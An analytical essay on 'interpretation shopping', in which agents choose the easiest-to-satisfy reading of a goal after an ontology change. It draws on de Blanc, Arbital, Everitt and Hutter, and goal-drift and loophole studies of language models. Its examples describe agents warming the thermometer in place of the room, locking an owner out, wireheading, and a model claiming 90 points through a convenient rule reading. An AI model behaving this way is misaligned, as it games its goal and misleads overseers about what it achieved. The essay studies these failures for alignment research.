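# Interpretation shopping: agents that choose the most easily satisfied reading of their goal

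## Goals, world models and why a goal may need translating

Interpretation shopping is when an agent, meaning any person or thing that acts to achieve a goal, could understand its goal in several ways and chooses the one that is easiest to satisfy. For example, someone who has vowed to read more might decide that subtitles count. The same behaviour also arises in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. An agent states its goal in terms of its picture of the world, and that picture can change. After a large enough change, the old statement may no longer refer to anything, and the agent has to restate its goal in the new terms. Several restatements may fit everything the agent has seen so far but imply different next actions.

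### Utility, hidden states and ontology

Decision theorists usually write a goal as a utility function, a rule that gives each possible state of the world a number, with higher numbers for the states the agent prefers. Plans rarely lead to one state for certain, so the agent compares them by expected utility. It imagines the states that an action could lead to, looks up the utility of each, and takes the average, weighted by probability:

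$$EU(a) = \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s)$$

If a warm room has utility 1 and a cold room 0, and the agent thinks switching on the heater has a 70% chance of warming the room, then switching it on has an expected utility of 0.7.

The agent does not see these states directly. It sees a thermometer reading, or the output of a camera, and infers what lies behind it, which is why modellers speak of hidden states. The set of states and objects in which the agent's model describes the world is its ontology. (Philosophers also use the word for the study of what exists. Computer scientists mean something humbler, the way a particular system represents its surroundings, and theirs is the sense at issue.)

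Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagines an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. Temperature depends on how atoms move, so the agent's utility function takes the motion of atoms as its input. Then the agent adopts quantum mechanics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, and its new ontology may not refer to them at all. De Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, in which a goal stated in the old ontology is no longer well defined in the new one. Until the agent resolves the crisis, it cannot plan, because it cannot score the futures it predicts.

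Pärnpuu (2016), in *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a master's thesis in philosophy, credits de Blanc with the first definition of the problem and adds a human case. A devout Christian who loses her faith may well go on helping the poor, but she used to understand that as obedience to God and now needs another account of what she is doing and why. Some transitions are easier, according to Pärnpuu. In philosophy of science, a "bridge law" is a statement that links the vocabulary of one theory to that of another, and the molecular theory of heat supplies one for temperature. An agent that has the right bridge law can translate its goal into the new theory. Pärnpuu expects the move to quantum theory to be harder because it requires both a finer description of the same objects and a wider understanding of how quantum effects behave.

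An agent would not need to translate its goal if the goal concerned only its own sensory inputs, whose format never changes. De Blanc rejects such goals because the inputs are a proxy for the changes in the world that the agent's builders want. The theory doesn't require one either. In *The Domain of Your Utility Function*, an earlier blog post, de Blanc notes that an agent can score its imagined futures by any property they have, such as how many people have ice cream cones.

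### De Blanc's translation map

De Blanc simplifies the situation to two ontologies, an old one, $O_0$, on which the programmers have defined a utility function $U$, and a new one, $O_1$, which the agent now considers more accurate. He would have the programmers' method translate the goal before anyone turns the agent on. The method uses a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones. The agent uses $\phi$ to find the old state that corresponds to a new one, then gives the new state the old state's utility, so the translated goal is $U \circ \phi$. A map from old states to new ones would be less useful, since it would give no value to a new state that no old state mapped to.

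The correspondence need not be sharp. De Blanc lets $\phi$ return a probability distribution over old states, so that the utility of a new state $s$ is an average:

$$U'(s) = \sum_{o} \phi(o \mid s)\,U(o)$$

The remaining difficulty is finding $\phi$. De Blanc considers only what he calls finite state models, which have a finite list of hidden states. At each time step, the model takes in the agent's action, moves to a state that depends probabilistically on the action and the previous state, and emits a sensor signal that depends probabilistically on the new state. One table of probabilities for each action (the transition matrix $T^x$ for action $x$) and one for the sensors (the output matrix $A$) specify the whole model. The old and new models must share the same actions and sensor signals, but their states may differ in any way.

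He wants the map to meet three conditions. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the labels of their states. If the models have exactly the same structure, the map should match them up exactly. If their structures are nearly the same, the match should be nearly exact. He includes the last condition because both models describe the same reality, so each should resemble it and therefore resemble the other. That seems fair when one model is a slightly corrected version of a building's floor plan, but it is much less obvious when one model describes atoms and the other describes quantum fields.

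To measure how close the two models are to having the same structure, de Blanc introduces a second map, from old states to new ones, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it need not be a true inverse. Each model should then be able to simulate the other. To simulate the new model with the old one, the agent translates a new state into old states with $\phi$, applies the old model's prediction for some action, and translates the result back with $\phi^{-1}$. The result should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of sensor readings should also agree after translation.

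For "close", de Blanc uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution $Q$ approximates another, $P$:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_i P_i \ln \frac{P_i}{Q_i}$$

It is zero when the two coincide, and infinite when $Q$ gives no probability to something that $P$ allows. De Blanc applies it column by column to the matrices, treats each model's own predictions as the true distribution $P$, and looks for the pair of maps that minimises the total:

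$$\sum_x D(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi) + D(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi) + \sum_x D(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi T_1^x\phi^{-1}) + D(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1})$$

(The formula displayed in the paper multiplies the sensor matrices by both maps, which their dimensions do not permit. The sensor terms above follow de Blanc's verbal description.)

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents’ Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, a forum discussion of the paper, one commenter asked why it uses this particular divergence, which is not symmetrical ($D(P\|Q)$ and $D(Q\|P)$ generally differ), and whether an agent that used it could change ontologies erratically. The total is symmetrical, because swapping both the two models and the two maps gives the same four terms. The asymmetry within each term is also useful, since it penalises a translation heavily for ruling out what actually happens and only mildly for being vague.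 This is an after-the-fact defence that de Blanc does not offer. Another commenter thought the search for an algorithm "doomed or at least highly premature", because choosing an ontology involves so many hard philosophical problems.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) treats an ontology as a function that assigns a list of feature values to each item in a common set. A linear ontology translation is a linear function that turns one ontology's list into the other's, exactly, for every item. The common set makes a translation simple to test, but de Blanc's two models share only actions and sensor signals, so he has to recover the correspondence from behaviour alone.

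### The corridor with a fifth place

De Blanc tries the method on one small example. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can move left or right, and a move into the end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors detect whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to be at the right end, so $U$ is 1 there and 0 elsewhere. Then it learns the corridor has five places.

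Most people would say that the agent should still go to the right end. De Blanc allows, "stretching plausibility a bit", that it might stand one step short of the right end, because the corridor is longer than expected. That reading takes the goal to be "three steps from the left end", which was the same place as "the right end" in the old corridor but is a different place in the new one. The agent could not have told the two goals apart from any experience it had in the old model.

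His program searched for the maps by hill climbing, starting from random values and repeatedly making small changes that reduced the mismatch. The best map it found is shown below, with the translated utility in the last column.

| New place | Old place 1 | Old place 2 | Old place 3 | Old place 4 | Translated utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.503 | 0.496 | 0 | 0 |
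| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The ends of the old corridor match the ends of the longer one, and the extra place in the middle corresponds about equally to the two old inner places. The translated goal is to stand at the right end of the longer corridor.

The reading "stand at the right end" survives because the sensors mark the right end in both models. Let $w$ be the probability with which the map sends new place 5 to the old right end. In place 5 the new model predicts the "right end" signal with certainty, while the old model, after translation, predicts it with probability $w$. The divergence for that column is $\ln(1/w)$, which is zero when $w$ is 1 and grows without limit as $w$ approaches zero, so a map that sent place 5 anywhere else would have an infinite mismatch. The reading "one step short" fails in the same way. Place 4 produces the "neither end" signal,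 and a map that treated it as the old right end with probability $v$ would add $\ln(1/(1-v))$, which grows without limit as $v$ approaches 1.

Goals about the inner places translate less well. Suppose the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same map then gives utility 1 to new place 2 and 0.503 to new place 3, so the agent gets about half the maximum utility for standing in a place that wasn't part of its old goal. Or suppose it had preferred to be further right, with utilities 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 across the four places. The translated utilities are 0, 0.33, 0.50, 0.67 and 1. In the old corridor this agent was indifferent between standing in an inner place and a coin toss between that place's two neighbours. The translation makes it prefer a coin toss between places 3 and 5, with expected utility 0.75, to standing in place 4 for certain, with utility 0.67. Evenly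 spaced utilities of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 would have kept it indifferent, and they represent "further right is better" just as well.

The fit is looser than de Blanc suggests. He observes that a round trip through both maps nearly recovers the starting state, but this holds for the two end places and not for the middle one. From the new ontology to the old and back, places 2 and 4 return to themselves with probability 0.715. The middle place does so with probability 0.276, less often than it ends up in place 2 or in place 4. The translated old model also predicts poorly. For a move to the right from the middle place, multiplying out the fitted matrices gives a probability of only about 0.36 for place 4, where the agent in fact arrives.

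The search also settled on several local optima, maps that no small change would improve but that are not the best available. De Blanc ran it ten times and reports the best result without describing the others. Ten runs take little computation in a corridor with five places. In a large ontology, an agent might have to use whatever map its search reached, and its goal would then depend partly on the random starting point. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc, defined only for a certain class of ontologies and computationally intractable for large ones. It is far from handling the temperature agent he began with, and he leaves open what to do about continuous models, time steps of different sizes and replaced sensors.

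### Whether the agent needs a translation at all

One objection is that a properly designed agent never has an ontological crisis. Such an agent starts with a prior, which assigns probabilities to hypotheses about the world, and a utility function, both defined over the states of a single ontology. Evidence can change the probabilities of these hypotheses but cannot introduce one from outside that ontology, so the utility function always applies. On this view, de Blanc's agent, which replaces one model with another, is just a peculiar design.

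Arbital's *Ontology identification problem*, a page that Pärnpuu attributes to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, describes a variant of AIXI, an idealised agent with unlimited computing power that considers every computable explanation of its inputs. The variant, "AIXI-atomic", considers only universes made of classical atoms. Its goal is to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms. AIXI-atomic lives in our universe and sees the results of quantum experiments, but it has no quantum hypotheses. The simplest explanation left to it is an enormous computer, built from classical atoms, that simulates quantum physics and controls what the agent's webcam shows. So the agent tries to maximise the diamond in the universe outside the simulation. According to the page, it is not obvious what the agent would do in practice.

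This thought experiment is about a machine that no one could build, but its logic is hard to fault. The agent had no crisis, but its builders got nothing they wanted. Arbital adds a point that seems to me more important for a theory of goals: an agent that gives zero probability to every universe of quarks behaves exactly like one that considers such universes possible and values them all equally. An agent that refuses to translate its goal has therefore, in effect, adopted a translation under which nothing in the world as physics describes it makes any difference to the goal.

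The agent would still need $\phi$ under a milder version of the objection, which lets it build any model for prediction and keeps the old ontology only for evaluation. It would have to convert its predictions into old states before it could score them, and $\phi$ is the rule for that conversion.

A different objection, from a commenter on the Arbital page, is that nobody serious would define "diamond" in terms of a hard-coded list of atoms. The agent would learn the concept from its perceptions, and whatever mechanism taught it the concept could teach it again under the new physics. This is persuasive for ordinary diamonds but weaker for borderline cases. Arbital's example is carbon-14, which forms the same chemical bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. An agent that learned "carbon" before it knew about neutrons never had to decide whether carbon-14 counts, and relearning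 the word from the same examples will not settle the question. Arbital concludes that redrawing a category's boundary decides a question of value.

Abram Demski (2020), in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, proposes dropping the utility function over possible worlds, where a possible world is a complete physical configuration. If the universe consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, such a function has to contain a beauty detector that works on quarks. Demski instead uses a framework due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which the agent assigns probabilities and values directly to events, such as "the room is warm". These events need not be built from complete worlds. The framework treats tables and quarks alike, since the agent infers both from experience. The values only have to be coherent, so the value of an event must equal the probability-weighted average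 of the values of the cases it divides into. If "the room is warm" divides into a dry case with probability 0.3 and value 1, and a damp case with probability 0.1 and value 0, then a warm room has value 0.75.

This approach is attractive because "the room is warm" remains an event with a value when the agent learns quantum mechanics, and the new physics only adds finer events beside it. A review below Demski's post accepts that the ontology problem is real but denies that this solves it. The reviewer argues that to solve it, one would need to specify the language in which the agent forms its propositions and how it revises their values as observations come in, and then prove something useful about the result. The reviewer also thinks the step unnecessary, because another theory, infra-Bayesian physicalism, handles changes of ontology and keeps utility functions, though it replaces ordinary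 expectations with a generalised kind and has some further caveats.

The reviewer seems right that the work remains to be done, and Jeffrey's averaging rule makes it possible to say which work. Let $N$ be a new, quantum-level event and let $O_1, O_2, \dots$ be the old events that exhaust the possibilities. Coherence requires

$$V(N) = \sum_i P(O_i \mid N)\,V(O_i \wedge N)$$

The probabilities $P(O_i \mid N)$ play the same role as de Blanc's map. His formula follows if we also assume that $V(O_i \wedge N) = V(O_i)$, meaning that once the agent knows the old description of a situation, no newly discovered detail matters to it. An agent may want to assume this, but coherence does not require it. The old value of "the room is warm" fixes only the average value over all the quantum-level ways a room can be warm, not the value of each one.

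## What it is to choose the easiest reading

Each candidate restatement of an agent's old goal in its new ontology is a reading, and formally a reading $r$ is just a utility function $U_r$ on the new states. A reading is admissible if it passes whatever test of fit the agent uses. The test might be a low score on de Blanc's mismatch measure, or it might be agreement with the old goal in every situation the agent has met so far. Each reading also has an attainable value, the highest expected utility the agent could get if that reading were its goal:

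$$V(r) = \max_a EU_r(a)$$

These terms allow an exact definition. An agent engages in interpretation shopping when

1. more than one reading of its goal is admissible,
2. its selection among them responds to their attainable values, and
3. it then acts on the reading it selected.

An agent is shopping if changing only how easy the readings are to satisfy, while keeping the evidence about what the goal meant the same, would change which reading it settles on. The agent need not intend this or calculate how well it could satisfy each reading. It might try readings one after another and stop at the first one that its current plan already satisfies, which also favours easy readings. An agent that always takes the reading with the shortest description is not shopping, even when that reading happens to be the easiest to satisfy.

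An agent must act on a reading to be interpretation shopping, so analysis alone does not count. A lawyer who lists four ways to read a contract and notes which would cost the client least has only supplied information. The client is interpretation shopping if she then carries out the cheapest version and considers the contract fulfilled.

No published work seems to use the phrase "interpretation shopping" in this sense, but two papers about agents that learn their goals come close. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) uses "motivated value selection" for an agent's manipulation of the process that gives it its values, so that its current values partly determine its later ones. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt and Hutter, 2016) describes an agent that steers its evidence towards "a more easily satisfied utility function". That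 phrase would also describe interpretation shopping, but the agents in both papers interfere with the evidence, for instance by asking leading questions or tampering with a sensor, whereas a shopper can leave the evidence alone and choose the easiest reading it allows.

Pärnpuu comes close to recommending the practice. It proposes that an agent whose surroundings turn out to be wider than its model allowed should estimate its rate of success under the old model and the new one, and keep whichever gives the better result. In one example, a program that learned to write from letters alone discovers punctuation. Its goal is to produce text that resembles human text, and punctuation improves the resemblance. The program's success is still measured by comparison with human text, so it is only choosing a better tool.

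A problem arises when an agent's measure of success changes along with its model. For example, an agent trying to feed everyone in a city might find a district missing from its map. Its success rate will be higher if it keeps using the old map. Pärnpuu seems aware of this danger, since he or she requires the goal to stay independent of such changes and warns that a faulty evaluation may still return a number.

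### A coin in a sealed box

De Blanc's measure can leave an exact tie between two readings. Suppose a coin lies in a sealed box. The agent's old model has two hidden states, heads and tails, and the agent wants heads, so $U$ is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. It can leave the box alone ("stay") or turn it over ("flip"), and its sensor shows the same symbol whatever happens. Then the agent adopts a new theory of the box, with two states called $a$ and $b$. In both models, staying preserves the state and flipping exchanges the two:

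$$T^{\text{stay}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad T^{\text{flip}} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The straight map matches heads with $a$ and tails with $b$, and the swapped map matches heads with $b$ and tails with $a$. With either map, translating a new state into an old one, flipping the coin in the old model, and translating the result back gives exactly the state that the new model predicts. The sensor predictions also agree, because there is only one symbol to predict. So all four terms of de Blanc's total are zero for both maps, which is the lowest possible score. Both maps also meet his condition that models with the same structure should match exactly. The names of the states can't be used to choose between the maps, since he requires the map to ignore them.

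The agent therefore has two readings that fit perfectly, "the coin should be in state $a$" and "the coin should be in state $b$". Now suppose the new theory puts the coin in state $a$ with probability 0.9, and flipping costs 0.05. (The 0.9 has to come from the theory itself, perhaps from an account of how people pack such boxes, because the sensor never reveals anything.)

| Reading | Stay | Flip | Attainable value |
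|---|---|---|---|
| "The coin should be in state $a$" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "The coin should be in state $b$" | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

A shopper takes the reading "$a$" and leaves the box alone. If the theory had given state $b$ a probability of 0.9, the two rows would have been swapped, and the shopper would have taken the reading "$b$" and still left the box alone. Whatever it believes about the coin, it concludes that the coin is probably as it should be. Its belief about the coin's state determines what it wants, although decision theory normally treats beliefs and wants as separate inputs.

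Leaving the box alone is the right choice, because an agent with no idea which state is heads has an even chance of heads either way, and flipping subtracts 0.05. The shopper's mistake is to expect 0.90 when its evidence supports only 0.5. This matters once it can learn more. Suppose someone who knows which state is heads offers to tell the agent for a fee of 0.2. An agent that considers the two maps equally likely should accept, because knowing the answer lets it get either 0.90 or 0.85. That averages 0.875, or 0.675 after the fee, compared with 0.5 without the answer. The shopper declines, because it has already decided what "heads" means and expects to gain nothing from the answer.

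The tie comes from a symmetry in the old model. If rearranging the old states leaves every transition table and sensor table unchanged, applying that rearrangement after any map gives a second map with exactly the same mismatch. De Blanc's corridor example has no such symmetry, because its sensors distinguish the two ends, and the actions "left" and "right" would do so even without the sensors. Most real situations are more like the corridor than the coin, so exact ties are probably rare. But an agent that accepts any map within some margin of the best one will often have several to choose from, and so will an agent whose past never included a case that would separate them.

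### A warm room

Consider an agent that looks after a room with a thermometer on the wall in one corner. Its old model contains a single quantity, the temperature of the room, which the thermometer shows. Its goal is to keep the room warm. Then it adopts a finer model, in which the air can be warm in one place and cold in another, and the thermometer is an object with a temperature of its own. "Keep the room warm" now has three readings:

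- **R1:** the air is warm throughout the room.
- **R2:** the air near the thermometer is warm.
- **R3:** the thermometer shows a high temperature.

Until now the agent has had one heater, which warms all the air evenly, and a thermometer that has always worked. So on every day so far, either all three conditions held or none did. All three readings are therefore admissible if the test is whether they fit the past.

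The agent now has three possible actions. It can heat the whole room at a cost of 0.30, which satisfies all three readings. It can heat the corner at a cost of 0.10, which satisfies R2 and R3. Or it can tape a small heating pad to the thermometer at a cost of 0.02, which satisfies only R3. Success is worth 1 under any reading, so each cell below is 1 if the action satisfies that reading and 0 if it doesn't, minus the cost of the action.

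| Action | Cost | R1: warm air throughout | R2: warm air near the thermometer | R3: thermometer shows a high temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat the whole room | 0.30 | **0.70** | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Heat the corner | 0.10 | −0.10 | **0.90** | 0.90 |
| Warm the thermometer | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.02 | **0.98** |

The bold figures are the attainable values. An agent with a settled goal looks down one column and picks the best action in it. A shopper looks over the whole table:

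$$(r^*, a^*) = \arg\max_{r,\,a} EU_r(a)$$

The largest entry is 0.98, so the agent selects R3 and warms the thermometer, but the room stays cold. Judged by R1, the agent has lost 0.02 and achieved nothing.

An agent that gave the three readings equal weight would heat the whole room, while one that fixed its reading before it knew how easy each was to satisfy might do any of the three things. The table also assumes that success is worth the same under every reading. The old goal doesn't support this assumption, because it never distinguished the readings. If warming the whole room were worth 1.5, R1 would yield 1.20 and the shopper would heat the room, so a shopper's choice can depend on how much each kind of success is worth as well as on how easy it is.

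An agent that ends up with R3 has not necessarily shopped for it. De Blanc's measure can lead an agent to the same reading without considering how easy it is to satisfy. Suppose that in the old model the thermometer never errs, and take a new state in which the room is cold but the thermometer shows a high temperature. Mapping this state to the old state "cold" would give an infinite mismatch, like the failed maps in the corridor, because the old model gives a "high" signal in a cold room zero probability. The sensor terms therefore favour a map that counts this state as "warm", as R3 does. If the old model instead gave a false "high" a probability of 1 in 100, the penalty would be $\ln 100$, or about 4.6, and the other terms could outweigh it.

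This agent has translated its goal badly, but it isn't interpretation shopping, because it would have arrived at the same translation even if warming the thermometer had been the hardest action available.

### Reinterpreting a goal honestly and changing it outright

Most reinterpretation has nothing to do with convenience. Pärnpuu's lapsed Christian goes on helping the poor, and it costs her as much as before.

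Another of Pärnpuu's examples distinguishes honesty from shopping more clearly. A medieval inventor who believes that witches cause disease builds a machine to eradicate witches, and measures its success by how much disease remains. The machine then learns that killing supposed witches has no effect on disease. If it concludes that the purpose was always to reduce disease, it faces the much harder job of dealing with bacteria and viruses. A shopper could instead reason that witches don't exist, so there are none left to eradicate, and report that the work is complete. Both readings adapt the inventor's goal to a world without witches.

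The hard case is one where the difficulty of a goal is evidence of what someone meant by it. Suppose a person asks an agent to keep a draughty barn warm, and heating the whole barn would cost three times what success is worth. The agent concludes that the person meant only the air around the workbench. Its choice depended on how much value it could attain under each reading, but it seems to have understood the request well, since people rarely ask for things they know to be ruinous.

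The cost of heating a barn is evidence about what the person meant only because the person presumably knew about it too. If the agent finds something the person could not have known about, such as a heating pad in a drawer that fits over the thermometer, the discovery makes R3 easier to satisfy but gives no evidence of what the person wanted. An agent that changes its reading because of the pad is therefore shopping, though it may not be if it changes its reading because barns are hard to heat.

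The test is harder to apply when the goal is the agent's own. Someone who vowed to read more both made the request and interprets it, so she has no separate speaker to consult. She can still ask whether, on the day she made the vow, she would have accepted reading subtitles as a way to keep it, but her memory of that day may not be impartial.

Changing a goal outright means adopting one that the old goal's test of fit would rule out. Armstrong points out, drawing on the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, that most values give an agent a motive to prevent any change in them, because keeping them is a means to satisfying them. In the warm room, an agent that has settled on R1 would use R1 to judge whether to adopt R3. Adopting R3 would lead it to warm the thermometer, which is worth −0.02 under R1, while keeping R1 would get it 0.70, so it refuses to change.

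This protection fails for an agent that has not yet settled on a reading. No single column of the table is its current standard, so the −0.02 does not count against moving to R3. An agent that would never knowingly abandon its goal can still choose the easiest reading of it, and that reading then becomes its standard.

*Technical Report* (2025) describes a case that is hard to classify. It evaluates goal drift, the tendency to move away from an assigned goal over time, in agents built on language models. In one setting, the agent was told to minimise emissions, and the competing goal was to maximise profit. The researchers tried different ways of pushing the agent off course. An email arguing that the agent could help pension funds by moving towards profit caused more drift than messages that bluntly demanded the move.

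If the agent's goal was to minimise emissions, an agent that turned to profit changed its goal, because profit is not a reading of "minimise emissions". But if the agent also had a broader background goal, such as "be helpful", then serving the pension funds is a good reading of that goal, and the email may have worked by offering that reading. The result doesn't show which happened, because people also respond more readily to reasons than to orders, whether or not the reasons change how they understand their task.

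The researchers also asked each model to state its goal at the end of the simulation, and had another language model judge whether the answer matched the assigned goal or the competing one. This check should catch an agent that has openly replaced its goal, but it is less likely to catch an interpretation shopper, which can repeat the original instruction word for word while acting on an easier reading of it.

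### Badly written goals and wireheading

Pärnpuu also discusses what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls perverse instantiation, in which a very capable agent satisfies the letter of its goal in a way that violates its programmers' intentions. For example, an agent told to make people smile paralyses their facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the programmers forbid direct interference with the muscles, the agent stimulates the part of the brain that controls them. Pärnpuu treats this as separate from the ontology problem, and almost its opposite. The ontology problem is to keep a goal's effect the same when the agent's model changes, whereas in perverse instantiation the goal was wrong from the start and somebody has to change it to match the intent.

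Perverse instantiation needs only one reading of the goal. If "make people smile" refers to the shape of people's mouths, it is clear enough what counts as success, and the agent finds an easy way to produce that shape. An agent shops for an interpretation only when its goal leaves open what would count as success.

*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* (2025) tests how language models respond to an ambiguous user request that conflicts with their system instructions, the standing orders that set up their task. In one scenario, a model's goal is to keep as many gold rings as possible, and the ambiguity lets it comply with a request while still satisfying that goal. When their objectives competed, the models selectively misunderstood ambiguous requests in favour of their instructions.

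In another scenario, a sentence of the form "A and B or C" determines a tax bracket. The sentence can mean "(A and B) or C" or "A and (B or C)". A model that exploits the loophole has to take whichever meaning leads to the lower tax, and that meaning switches when the percentages are reversed. This is the same test as moving the coin's 0.9 from state $a$ to state $b$, because the wording stays fixed and only the payoffs change.

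Loophole exploiters differ from shoppers in what they know and want. According to *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, an agent that exploits a loophole has to represent its own goals, infer someone else's, and recognise both that they conflict and that the instruction is ambiguous. A shopper may have only one goal and be unsure what it means.

A critic might reply that the warm room does contain a second goal, because the agent pays a cost for heat and would like to keep the cost down. On this view shopping is just loophole exploitation by an agent that wants to save effort. The coin shows why this is wrong. Make flipping free, but let it fail one time in ten, in which case the coin stays as it was. Under the reading "$a$", the agent leaves the box alone and succeeds with probability 0.90. Under "$b$" its best action is to flip, and the coin ends up in state $b$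 with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The shopper still takes the reading "$a$", although doing so saves no effort or resources and serves no other goal. The two readings differ only in how likely the shopper is to succeed.

Wireheading is securing the signal of success instead of success itself. Everitt and Hutter illustrate it with a chess program that receives a reward of 1 for winning and −1 for losing. A sufficiently intelligent program would realise that it could modify its sensors to always report the maximum reward, and would then have no need to win. Ring and Orseau, in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study agents that can modify their own inputs at will, an ability they call the "delusion box".

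Warming the thermometer resembles wireheading, but an agent can shop for an easy reading without wireheading. If it couldn't reach the thermometer, it could select R2 and heat the corner, which would warm real air, though perhaps less of it than the owner wanted. Wireheading also doesn't require shopping, because the goal of maximising a reward signal has only one reading, and the chess program that rewires its sensors has understood that goal correctly.

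The difficult case is a shopper that has selected R3. Everitt and Hutter note that some utility functions directly endorse tampering of this kind. If R3 is the agent's goal, a high number on the thermometer is itself success, just as warming a thermometer isn't cheating for a technician who tests them. In the owner's living room, warming the thermometer is wireheading if "keep the room warm" meant warm air and ordinary success if it meant R3. The agent can't settle which was meant by reporting which reading it holds, since it chose R3 only because warming the thermometer with a heating pad is easier than heating the room.

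## Why a search over readings drifts towards trivial goals

An agent that selects readings by attainable value never loses by finding one more. Let $R$ be the set of admissible readings it has found so far. The most it can get by choosing among them is

$$M(R) = \max_{r \in R} V(r)$$

A new reading either raises $M(R)$ or leaves it unchanged, because the agent can ignore any reading that yields less than the best one it already has. The agent's goal therefore tends to get easier as it searches. In the warm room, an agent that has thought only of warm air throughout the room (R1) can get 0.70. If it then thinks of warm air near the thermometer (R2), it can get 0.90, and thinking of a high number on the thermometer (R3) raises this to 0.98.

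The drift ends at a trivial reading, one that every outcome satisfies. If success is worth 1 under every reading, an agent that adopts a trivial reading gets 1 by doing nothing, and no other reading can yield more.

A test of fit catches some trivial readings. If the agent has ever counted a room as cold, then "any temperature counts as warm" contradicts its own record. But a reading can be demanding for years and then become trivial. Suppose the agent's new model includes the people in the room, and somebody has always been there. Then "nobody in the room should be cold" (R4) has agreed with "the room should be warm" every day so far. When the owner goes on holiday, the room is empty and every temperature satisfies R4. The agent could also empty the room itself by locking the owner out. If doing so reduces its score by 0.01, R4 yields 0.99, which beats the thermometer's 0.98.

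Engineers who check hardware and software designs call this vacuous satisfaction. In *Vacuity in Testing*, Ball and Kupferman give the example of a requirement that every request is eventually followed by a grant. A system meets this requirement if nobody ever sends it a request.

### How the odds rise with the number of readings

Suppose each admissible reading has a 5% chance of being trivial, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of $n$ readings is trivial is then $1 - 0.95^n$. The table also shows the result when each reading has a 20% chance of being trivial.

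| Admissible readings | At least one trivial, if each has a 5% chance | At least one trivial, if each has a 20% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% |
| 3 | 14% | 49% |
| 10 | 40% | 89% |
| 50 | 92% | over 99.9% |

An agent that picks the most easily satisfied reading ends up with a trivial one whenever its list contains one. An agent that picked one of the 50 readings at random would get a trivial one only 5% of the time, and a longer list would not change that. So having many readings is harmless in itself, and the problem comes from selecting among them by value.

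The 5% is only an illustration. Ball and Kupferman quote a hardware verification team's experience that "typically 20% of specifications pass vacuously" when engineers first check a new design. The 20% doesn't carry over directly, because those specifications were separate requirements, not rival readings of one goal. It does suggest that people trying to write a demanding requirement quite often write one that their system meets trivially.

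Whether the readings are independent matters more than the exact percentage. If ten readings all become trivial when the room is empty, they count as one, and the chance of finding a trivial reading stays at 5%. Fifty readings that fall into ten such groups give a 40% chance, not 92%. To raise its chance, an agent therefore has to find readings that differ in what would satisfy them, rather than just rephrase its goal.

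### How attainable value gets into the selection

Few designers would deliberately tell an agent to choose its goal by how easy it is, but they can do so by accident. Consider a lenient judge, who approves any plan that does well under some acceptable reading. This sounds reasonable, since the judge isn't insisting on one disputed interpretation. But the order in which one takes two maxima makes no difference:

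$$\max_a \max_r EU_r(a) = \max_r \max_a EU_r(a)$$

An agent that plans to please the lenient judge (the left side) chooses the same action as a shopper (the right side).

A judge who waits to see the outcome before picking a reading is even more lenient. In the example of the coin in a sealed box, the agent could expect at most 0.90 under either reading. If the judge opens the box and then accepts whichever reading fits, the agent gets 1, because the coin has to be in one state or the other. Choosing the reading afterwards makes the goal trivial, even though neither reading is trivial by itself. According to Arbital, a theory of goal translation should establish, among other things, that the agent treats the boundaries of its goal's objects as "a historical fact" and not as something that its future decisions could settle.

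*Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes* contains an example of such an accident. The researchers told a language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to get as many points as it could in a card game with an ambiguous scoring rule. In its written reasoning, the model first applied the rule in the ordinary way and got 10 points. The researchers show it then looking for any valid interpretation that would give 90, finding one, and claiming the 90. The instruction to maximise was about the score, but the model applied it to the meaning of the rule as well. (The researchers caution that written reasoning may not faithfully explain what a model does.)

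Attainable value can also enter because the old goal has nothing to say about the new states. Suppose an agent does care about fit, and scores each reading by

$$S(r) = V(r) - \lambda D(r)$$

where $D(r)$ measures how badly the reading fits the old goal and $\lambda$ is how much the agent cares about fit. One might expect a large enough $\lambda$ to stop the shopping. It does so only if the readings differ in fit. R1, R2 and R3 fit the past equally well, so the penalty is the same for all three, and the agent picks R3 however large $\lambda$ is.

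The number of tied readings grows quickly with the number of new kinds of situation. If the new ontology has ten kinds that the old one could not describe, and each either counts as success or doesn't, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ ways to extend the old goal, all consistent with it. Half of these extensions count as success whichever new kind of situation the agent can reach most easily, so an agent that is free to choose an extension can choose one of those.

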